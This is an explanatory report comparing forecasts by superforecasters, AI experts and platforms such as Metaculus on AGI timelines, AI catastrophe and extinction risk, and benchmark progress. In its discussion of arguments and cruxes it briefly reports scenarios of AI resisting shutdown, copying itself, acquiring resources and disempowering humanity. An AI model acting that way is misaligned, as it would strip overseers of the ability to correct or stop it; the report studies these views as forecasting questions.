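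The superforecasters' median answers gave advanced AI a 5% chance by 2035, a 50% chance by 2060 and a 95% chance by 2120. A straight line between the first two points gives about 14% by 2040, the year by which Metaculus users gave general AI a 50% chance. The same line reaches 25% in 2046, while 80,000 Hours puts the 25% date at 2048 in its text and 2047 in its summary table. Participants didn't enter a 25% date, so all three dates depend on how one interpolates between their answers.

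The answer format can't explain why the superforecasters' dates were so late. The XPT's experts were asked the same question, for the same three points and under the same incentives, and their median was 2046. The nine AI specialists among them also had a median of 2046, with 5% and 95% points at 2029 and 2100.

Months of discussion didn't bring the superforecasters and the AI experts together. The spread of the superforecasters' median dates, measured by standard deviation, fell by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among the AI experts rose by 35%.

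Forecasters with strong records don't always give late dates. In January 2023, Samotsvety, whose members also have strong records, gave a 63% chance of AGI by 2050. The straight line through the XPT superforecasters' answers gives about 32% for the same year. Samotsvety defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts. 80,000 Hours also treats this as Metaculus' definition, and it puts Samotsvety's chance by 2030 at about 28%, while Hadshar puts it at 31%.

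OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, between the two sets of forecasts. This may explain part of the difference, because earlier in 2022 Samotsvety had itself given considerably later dates. According to 80,000 Hours, Samotsvety's members had also engaged much more deeply with AI than the XPT superforecasters had, and had come to the group partly through an interest in AI.

Samotsvety's forecast is now almost four years old. Eli Lifland, one of Samotsvety's leaders, has since worked on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, a research group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI down substantially. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no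 AI. This forecast covers a single occupation and isn't a joint Samotsvety estimate, so it can't simply replace the older dates.

### Five experts on the Bostrom question

On the XPT's other question, whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, the median answers were:

| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
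| Experts, all fields | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts on AI | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The groups disagreed mostly about when AGI would arrive. They all thought it likely by 2100, and their probabilities for that date differed by 12 percentage points. Their probabilities for 2050 differed by more than 25 points.

The figures for experts on AI come from five people, so each median is one person's answer. If five AI experts were picked at random, there would be about a 6% chance (2 × ½⁵) that all five fell on the same side of the median for AI experts in general. Even the full range of their answers would then miss that median, and the middle answer alone could be far off. These five also weren't a random sample, since they had volunteered for a long tournament and stayed in it.

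The standard deviation of the five people's answers also roughly tripled during the tournament, though one or two of them could have caused that in such a small group. The median for all experts was almost the same as the median for these five, at a 45.5% chance by 2050, but this is weak confirmation because the wider group included them.

More experts answered the survey after the tournament. All 59 gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2070, and the 23 who specialized in AI gave 20%, compared with the superforecasters' 13%. On this evidence, the specialists still thought AGI was more likely than the superforecasters did, but by a much smaller margin than on the Bostrom question. The survey's stricter definition of AGI may have reduced the margin by lowering everyone's probabilities.

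Large minorities expected AGI earlier than the medians suggest. About 26% of superforecasters and 36% of experts gave it at least an even chance by 2070. In the same survey, about 38% of superforecasters and 61% of experts agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years. The two-year difference between the deadlines can't explain the higher percentages. Respondents, especially the experts, seem to have been more willing to agree with the statement than to give AGI at least an even chance.

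### Superforecasters are no longer the late group

In 2022, the XPT superforecasters put advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. In spring 2026, the LEAP superforecasters gave the earlier date, with the Forecasting Research Institute reporting a median of 2047 for them and 2050 for experts. The LEAP dates assume that the panel will recognize AGI before 2100, but both groups gave the same probability of that happening, so this condition doesn't explain the reversal.

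A three-year difference is small compared with the experts' own middle range, which runs from 2039 to 2065. It is safer to say that the 14-year gap has disappeared than that superforecasters now expect AGI sooner. The experts are also different people from those in the XPT, who included specialists in existential risk. If such specialists tend to expect AGI early, replacing them would have moved the experts' date later even if nobody changed their mind.

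Superforecasters on the LEAP panel do seem to have raised their expectations of AI. The institute asked the same panelists in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040, using the writer Nate Silver's scale, which rates technologies from 1 to 10. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap roughly halved, but the superforecasters still expected slightly less impact.

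Superforecasters expected faster progress in software than experts did. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Superforecasters therefore expected some abilities sooner, but slightly smaller effects from them by 2040.

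### Why are Metaculus' dates still earlier?

**Old surveys** explain part of the gap with ESPAI. Its HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 editions, so even a one-year-old answer can be badly out of date. 80,000 Hours expected that researchers would have given still earlier dates by 2025. But age can't explain the 20-year gap in October 2022, when both forecasts were current. It also can't explain why LEAP's experts gave 2050 in spring 2026, when Metaculus users expected general AI in the early 2030s.

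**Reliance on base rates** could explain the XPT superforecasters' late dates. A base rate is how often similar events have happened before, and a forecaster who starts from one will be slow to predict an unprecedented event. The teams' written arguments contain some of this reasoning. Participants warned against giving recent progress too much weight compared with the longer record, and pointed out that earlier predictions of advanced AI, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, had failed. They also mentioned possible shortages of training data, diminishing returns, wars and economic downturns.

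The superforecasters gave a 2.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, far faster than it ever has, while the experts gave 19%. Participants used arguments from base rates, but nobody measured how much those arguments moved their dates. By 2026 superforecasters no longer gave later dates than experts. If base rates led them to give later dates in 2022, they have since either relied less on base rates or found that other evidence outweighs them.

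The evidence on **familiarity with AI** is mixed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and found those forecasts too slow as well. This supports the idea that people closer to the technology expect faster progress, at least over a year or two.

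Hadshar put some of the XPT superforecasters' answers into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates when the computing power needed to train transformative AI will become attainable. Cotra's own inputs gave about a 46% chance by 2050, and the superforecasters' gave about 20%. Hadshar kept Cotra's estimate of the computation required, so the difference came from the other inputs. According to 80,000 Hours, events have already falsified the superforecasters' predictions about growth in training compute, the amount of computation used to train AI models. People who don't follow the field are more likely to make that kind of mistake.

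But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because ESPAI's respondents publish AI research and still gave much later dates than Metaculus users. 80,000 Hours argues that expertise in one type of algorithm doesn't make someone good at judging trends across the field. ESPAI's answers offer some support for this. The median respondent saw only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, even though the combined forecast gave about a 25% chance that machines could do every task by then. The two figures come from different ways of combining answers, but that probably doesn't explain a fivefold difference.

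**Who takes part** may matter most for the gap between Metaculus and LEAP, but the evidence is thin. 80,000 Hours suspects that people who forecast AGI on Metaculus are unusually interested in AI. This is plausible because answering is voluntary and people who think AGI is far off have little reason to keep returning to the question. Metaculus' weighting would strengthen the effect. About 1,800 people have forecast on weakly general AI, but under the site's formula, the newest forecasts, from at most about 60 people, carry half the total weight. If these people mostly follow AI closely, the community prediction mainly reflects their views.

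Samotsvety's early dates are consistent with this, because its members combined strong records with an interest in AI. But it isn't clear whether learning about AI leads people to expect AGI sooner or expecting AGI soon draws them to the subject. Selection bias among ESPAI's respondents probably doesn't explain why its dates are later than Metaculus's. If optimists about the field were more likely to respond, the survey's dates would be too early and the true gap even larger.

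## How far apart are their estimates of catastrophe and extinction?

By 2026 experts and superforecasters gave similar dates for AGI, but in 2022 they had disagreed sharply about whether AI would kill people on a huge scale. The XPT also covered nuclear war and pandemics, and AI was the risk on which the two groups were furthest apart in percentage points. A catastrophe, in the tournament's terms, meant that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that AI wipes humanity out or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Participants didn't have to assume that AGI would arrive first. Hadshar gives the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

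| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', but the ratio fell to 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100. This suggests that the groups disagreed partly about how soon AI could become dangerous. Ratios between such small probabilities are unreliable, though, because few people have a feel for the difference between one in five thousand and one in a million.

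The superforecasters considered AI an important risk despite their low estimates. They thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, although they thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

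Different AGI dates explain only a little of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The median was 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. Without that assumption, the same respondents had given medians of 0.225% and 2%. Assuming early AGI therefore reduced the ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' medians from about nine to six, so most of the disagreement was about what AGI would do. For extinction by 2200, under the same assumption, the medians were 3% and 7%. These comparisons are rough because the follow-up question didn't specify AI as the cause of extinction.

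### The broader events in ESPAI and on Metaculus

AI Impacts asked AI researchers about a wider range of bad outcomes. All its questions except the first in this table covered "disempowerment", in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Grace and colleagues report these results for 2023:

| Event | Deadline | Assumption | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run impact, such as extinction | None | HLMI will exist | 5% | 9% |
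| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | None | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from failure to control advanced AI | None | None | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 100 years | None | 5% | 14.4% |

Researchers asked about extinction or disempowerment from failing to control AI gave a median of 10%, while those asked about AI advances in general gave 5%, even though loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to these outcomes and so can't be more likely. AI Impacts gave each person only one of the two wordings, so nobody contradicted themselves. Naming a specific cause may have made disaster easier to imagine. The 100-year deadline had no effect on the median and lowered the mean only slightly, which suggests that many respondents paid little attention to it.

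The means are roughly two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. One in ten respondents put at least a 25% chance on extremely bad outcomes. Comparing ESPAI's mean of 14.4% with the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% therefore exaggerates a gap that is already large.

Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected HLMI sooner than those surveyed in 2022, but they weren't more worried about it. The mean chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances hardly changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

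All these figures depend on who answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics. People who publish there might give higher or lower estimates. In a much more extreme case, organizers at Harvard University put a version of the ESPAI question to people who had chosen to attend a public event on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% before the event. The wording and answer format differed slightly from the ESPAI's, and the audience answered more than two years later, but self-selection probably explains much of the difference from the ESPAI result.

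The Metaculus forecasts that Hadshar lists, from around 2023, lie between those of the XPT's two groups. Users gave a 3.99% chance that an AI failure would reduce the human population by more than 10% by 2100, and a 1.9% chance of extinction by then. Hadshar warns that Metaculus and the XPT may use different definitions. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's XPT announcement, Samotsvety's estimate was also higher than the average superforecaster's, but the comment gives no figure.

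Some prominent researchers give far higher numbers than any of these groups. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Others have issued warnings without a number. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). These statements are more recent than the surveys, but people who publish warnings aren't a representative sample of their field.

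### What LEAP's panelists expected in 2026

LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included almost the same catastrophe question as the XPT. More than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period would have to die by its end, with AI as the cause. This time panelists gave separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians:

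| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the difference is more than twelvefold. A world with rapid progress might also differ in other ways, such as having weaker regulation, so speeding AI up would not necessarily multiply the risk by five. Still, optimists and pessimists on the panel both wrote that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before one killed 10% of humanity.

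Neither scenario gives the experts' overall forecast, but an earlier wave allows a rough estimate. In that wave, experts gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Those numbers were expected shares of the panel, so treating them as probabilities is questionable. If the risk in the remaining, moderate scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is about 4% to 8%.

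Panelists also forecast the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert put it at 15% by 2100 if AI progressed rapidly. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk separately for each person, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. Others considered the main non-AI risks substantial in their own right.

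Forecasts of a much smaller disaster were far higher. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens by then, both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the medians implies an overall chance by 2035 of about 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters. Panelists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

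The other questions in the wave concerned crime and politics:

- **Cybercrime:** The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress, or $70 billion with rapid progress.
- **Authoritarianism:** With rapid progress, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.
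- **Restrictions on AI:** Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

### Has the gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed?

Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about the smaller disaster, which reverses the pattern of 2022. But the threshold for that disaster is 50 deaths, while the threshold for a global catastrophe is 10% of humanity, or more than 800 million people. Someone can expect a fatal accident with an AI-controlled system and still think a global catastrophe is very unlikely, so the reversal is weak evidence about whether the old disagreement has shrunk.

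The catastrophe question would be a better test, but the institute's article on Wave 9 gives only the experts' medians for it. LEAP's experts seem less worried than the XPT's AI experts, who in 2022 gave a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 with no assumption about progress. LEAP's experts gave 10% even when they assumed rapid progress.

Recruitment probably explains much of this fall. According to a comment that quotes the XPT report, about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, among whom concern about AI risk is common, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. LEAP instead looked for the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. If the superforecasters still put the chance of catastrophe near 2%, the gap between them and the experts would now be smaller even if nobody had changed their mind.

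The superforecasters' estimate may have risen. They now give earlier dates for AGI, although in answer to a different question, and in 2022 their estimate of extinction risk more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI by 2070. But ESPAI's respondents didn't become more worried when their dates moved earlier. It is unclear whether the gap on catastrophe has narrowed.

### Eighty hours of argument

The XPT's organizers paid people to persuade one another, yet the groups' estimates barely changed. Some participants blamed the format. One doubted that written comments had ever changed their mind about anything so complex, and would have preferred calls. Another wondered whether working in teams had made people stubbornly loyal to their own side.

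In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether closer engagement would narrow disagreement about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree. The institute chose 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 AI experts who were concerned about the risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other members of the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the two sides read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

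The skeptics and the concerned group both estimated the probability of an "existential catastrophe" from AI by 2100. The term covered extinction, as well as any collapse that keeps either the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Not all of this small movement was due to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said that policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

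The two sides could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. But the institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the final gap of more than 160-fold doesn't show how far apart typical experts and superforecasters are.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their views about 2100. The best one was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

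This seems surprisingly little, since the skeptics agreed that such a finding would be alarming. The institute's research director explains why in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The skeptics would have raised their estimate from about 0.1% to 1%, but they saw only about a 1% chance that the finding would occur. A consistent forecaster's current estimate has to equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is:

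0.1% = (1% × 1%) + (99% × *x*)

Solving for *x* gives about 0.09%. The skeptics therefore thought it 99% likely that the answer would leave their estimate almost unchanged, though an unexpected answer could still change it a lot.

Most other cruxes mattered mainly to one side. Skeptics would have changed their estimates most in response to new lethal technologies or AI systems that visibly sought power. The concerned participants would have responded more to progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They would also have changed their estimates if major powers went to war, which could set off a race to build more capable AI. Neither side put much weight on the near-term economic effects of AI.

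The most and least concerned participants in the XPT had already largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so differences over short-range questions might not explain the disagreement. People who thought AI especially dangerous also tended to give higher estimates of the risk from pandemics and nuclear weapons, so some of the difference may come from general views about how fragile the world is.

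The two sides in the collaboration nearly agreed about the risk over a much longer period. Skeptics gave a 30% chance, and concerned participants 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, a halving of the population and a collapse in human well-being. Both sides also thought it about 90% likely that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450.

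### The case for each side

The concerned participants started from the example of humans, who drove less intelligent large mammals to extinction on most continents, often without intending to. XPT participants who expected high risk added that an AI might resist being shut down because a shutdown would keep it from achieving its goals. They also expected companies to give AI control of important systems because that would be more efficient, and they thought safety research was progressing more slowly than AI.

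Skeptics in the XPT answered that AI systems wouldn't have ill intent. This reply misses part of the argument, since an AI could resist shutdown to finish a task without being hostile to people. Their more relevant replies were that governments could keep AI out of critical systems, that safety research was growing, and that AI could help with it. Whether these measures would be enough depends largely on how much warning people get.

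The skeptics argued first that the world usually changes slowly. They also stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, since millions of people live in remote places, an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them, and people would defend themselves. Participants on the other side replied that an AI wouldn't have to hunt anyone down, because it might use up resources that people need to survive or make the planet uninhabitable while pursuing another goal.

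The difficulty of killing everyone is a better argument against extinction than against a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity. The XPT superforecasters' answers fit this, since they thought catastrophe nearly six times as likely as extinction. The argument is weaker still against disempowerment, because an AI could take control and leave remote villages alone. ESPAI's question includes disempowerment, but the adversarial collaboration's definition counts it only if the population or the economy also collapses. One commenter on that project thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general.

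The sides also disagreed about how far to trust a long chain of reasoning. Hadshar cites an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who divided the risk by 2070 into steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. He gave a 65% chance that advanced planning systems would become possible and affordable, 80% that there would be strong incentives to use them, 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 65% that some systems would seek power in ways that did enormous damage. Multiplying the four gives about 14%, and Carlsmith's estimate for an existential catastrophe was 5%.

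Halving each of the four numbers would reduce the 14% to about 0.8%, so two people who disagree only moderately at each step can end up more than tenfold apart. Skeptics doubted that such arguments were useful for forecasting and wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems first. The concerned participants thought that by then it might be too late to respond.

The skeptics expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically important cognitive work by 2100, but not to become the dominant force in the world for another 350 years. Some argued that physical abilities would also matter and that a "long tail" of tasks would still need people. The institute lists the gap between these two forecasts among the questions that need more research.

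### Why platforms are bad at eliciting extinction forecasts

Suppose a Metaculus user believes there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 and wants the best possible score. The user will be scored only if humanity survives, in which case a forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 and a forecast of 0% gets a perfect score of 0. Entering 0% is therefore always the better choice. Users may still say what they believe, but the scoring rule doesn't reward them for it.

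Prediction markets have the same problem with payouts. Nobody would be alive to collect on a contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct, so it is worthless to anyone who plans to keep it, however likely extinction is. A contract could instead pay $1 in 2100 if humanity survives, but at 4% interest that dollar is worth only about 5 cents today. Prices in such a market would mostly reflect interest rates and people's hopes of reselling their contracts.

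The XPT's bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts offered a way around this. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best gave a median 0.088% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%. Both are well below the medians for their full groups. But the top fifth of experts was only five people, and nobody yet knows whether people with this skill forecast the distant future more accurately. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting one another. Hadshar suggests this may be because they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

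Even without bad incentives, people struggle to estimate the probability of very unlikely events. In a related experiment that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates estimated existential risk from AI to be almost a million times lower when the question included examples of low-probability events expressed as odds. Commenters on the XPT announcement disagreed about whether the examples or the use of odds caused the drop. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the XPT's participants, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter pointed out that an effect a thousand times smaller would still change the estimates enormously.

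Karger says that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events, and that the XPT's numbers could be too high or too low. Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to reward. For example, if an AI-driven event kills 50 people in 2031, the LEAP panelists who thought it likely can still be paid.

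## Who was closer on the questions asked between 2016 and 2023?

Forecasts about test scores can be checked within a few years, unlike forecasts about extinction. On the AI questions asked between 2016 and 2023, Metaculus users and the XPT's AI experts were closer than superforecasters, and nearly everyone underestimated how fast language models would improve. But the sources rarely answered the same question, and the few direct comparisons rest on a handful of tests whose scores rose for similar reasons.

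### Experts against superforecasters in the XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for four questions about what AI systems can do. Three of them asked for the best score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare models:

- **MATH** consists of problems from high school mathematics contests. Models have to produce an answer instead of choosing from a list.
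- **MMLU** consists of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, from high school to professional level.
- **QuALITY** consists of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long, written so that skimming isn't enough.

The fourth question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

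| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

For the benchmarks, these numbers are presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, since the chance of any exact score is tiny. A group whose median forecast was right would then have given 50%, so the experts were nearly right about QuALITY. Both groups' forecasts were too low on all four questions, and the superforecasters' were lower each time.

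If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of their separate chances. That product is about 0.2% (1 in 500) for the experts' forecasts and about 0.003% (1 in 32,000) for the superforecasters'. Someone who had considered the two groups equally likely to be the better guide to AI would now favor the experts by the ratio of these chances, about 65 to 1. Per question, the ratio is about 2.8 to 1 (the fourth root of 65).

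But the outcomes weren't independent. Larger models trained on more data got better at mathematics, exams and reading at the same time, so a forecaster who underestimated that trend would have been too low on all four questions. In the extreme case, a single cause decides all four results, and whenever the least likely one happens, the other three do too. The chance of all four is then the chance of the least likely one, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, so the ratio falls to 3.7 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere between 3.7 and 65, probably nearer the low end, because all four questions depended so heavily on language models. The expert group was also small. Only nine AI specialists gave a date for advanced AI in the same tournament.

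The experts' advantage disappears across all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but not overall, and they did worse on two questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. These results don't show whether the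 AI experts understood their field better or whether experts in both fields were simply more optimistic about the technology they worked on, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate.

Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a gap like that between the 50th and 3rd percentiles. But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On the AI benchmarks, the no-change rule would almost certainly have done worse than either group.

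The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend. The institute's finding that individuals forecast poorly therefore applies only partly to the group medians people usually quote.

### Hypermind's miss in 2022

The closest thing to a contest between a crowd platform and a panel began in August 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Its forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Besides MATH and MMLU, they forecast Something Something v2, which tests whether a model can recognize actions in short videos, and a version of CIFAR-10 in which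 someone has altered small images to fool the model. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared their predictions with the first year's results:

| Benchmark | Hypermind's forecast for June 2022 | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered CIFAR-10 images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were above the range that the forecasters had considered 90% likely, but progress on altered images was slower than they expected.

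The miss on MATH depended on a single paper. Google researchers published their Minerva model's result on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline, according to *Language models surprised us*, an essay in the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The best score published before that was about 7%. If the paper had come out two days later, Hypermind's 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The size of the error was therefore partly bad luck, but the forecasters were still too confident. They had considered any score above 20% extremely unlikely, even though few teams had tried the benchmark.

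Hypermind's forecasters may not have tried very hard. The $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark covered four years and 60 to 70 participants, so the average payout was about $20 per participant for each year's forecast. The site also limited how wide a range they could enter on some questions. Steinhardt checked these explanations against a separate forecast from the group Samotsvety. He paid the group about $2,500, and its members could enter any range. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be above 50.3%, and models reached that score four years early.

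Eli Lifland of Samotsvety had also forecast the 2022 scores. In a comment on Steinhardt's post, Lifland called the MATH prediction poor and thought the result would very likely have been above its 95th percentile even without the site's limits. For MMLU, Lifland gave about a 40% chance that the result would have fallen inside the 90% range if the format had been freer. Steinhardt had expected even less progress than Hypermind, and guessed that most machine learning researchers would have done worse still, though nobody had recorded those researchers' forecasts in advance.

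### Metaculus did better in 2023

After the surprise of 2022, Steinhardt published personal forecasts for June 2023 on MATH and MMLU, and Metaculus opened questions meant to resolve the same way as Hypermind's. The forecasts dated from July 2022, though Hypermind's stayed open until mid-August. Steinhardt scored all three sets of forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%. In mid-July 2022, the median forecast for that score was 74% on Metaculus, about four points too high, and 64.1% on Hypermind, about five and a half points too low. Steinhardt judged Hypermind's forecast the better of the two because its range was narrower and still contained the result.

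The MMLU result decided which forecasts were closer. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%, far above Hypermind's median forecast of 72.5% and the rest of its range. Steinhardt had said in advance that Hypermind's forecast was too pessimistic, since combining the strengths of two existing models would already have given about 74%. Metaculus expected much higher scores and was slightly more accurate than Steinhardt. The results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

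Metaculus therefore beat Hypermind's paid forecasters mostly because of one question. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month and could have read Steinhardt's published reasoning, but some of their forecasts may have been left over from 2021. A commenter who had taken part asked whether old entries still counted, and thought Hypermind's traders were less well informed. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, so old ones have little influence. Its better result may owe as much to this weighting as to its users' judgment.

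The near tie between Metaculus and Steinhardt isn't independent confirmation either, because Steinhardt adjusted his MATH forecast towards the community prediction after seeing it. Still, his reasoning held up fairly well. Most of the possible sources of improvement he listed for MATH occurred, though he left out an important one, that newer models would be trained on more data as well as being larger. On MMLU, he correctly expected the gains to come from general improvements in language models, not from methods designed for the test.

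The MATH result depended on the rules too. A technique in the winning paper raised accuracy by about ten more points, but its training data broke the contest's rules. With looser rules, the June result would have been about 80%, well above the median on either site. In August 2023, another paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 when the model could run computer code. Commenters disagreed about whether this should count towards later forecasts. One argued that many contest problems become trivial with a program that tries every option. Another saw no rule against running code in the Metaculus question.

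### Where the XPT fits in

The XPT forecasts were for scores in 2024 and 2030, so in 2023 Steinhardt couldn't yet compare them with results. Steinhardt compared them with Metaculus' latest forecast for 2024 instead, because it drew on nearly a year of extra information. In August 2023, Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the AI experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. Scores should exceed a well-calibrated group's 95th percentile 5% of the time.

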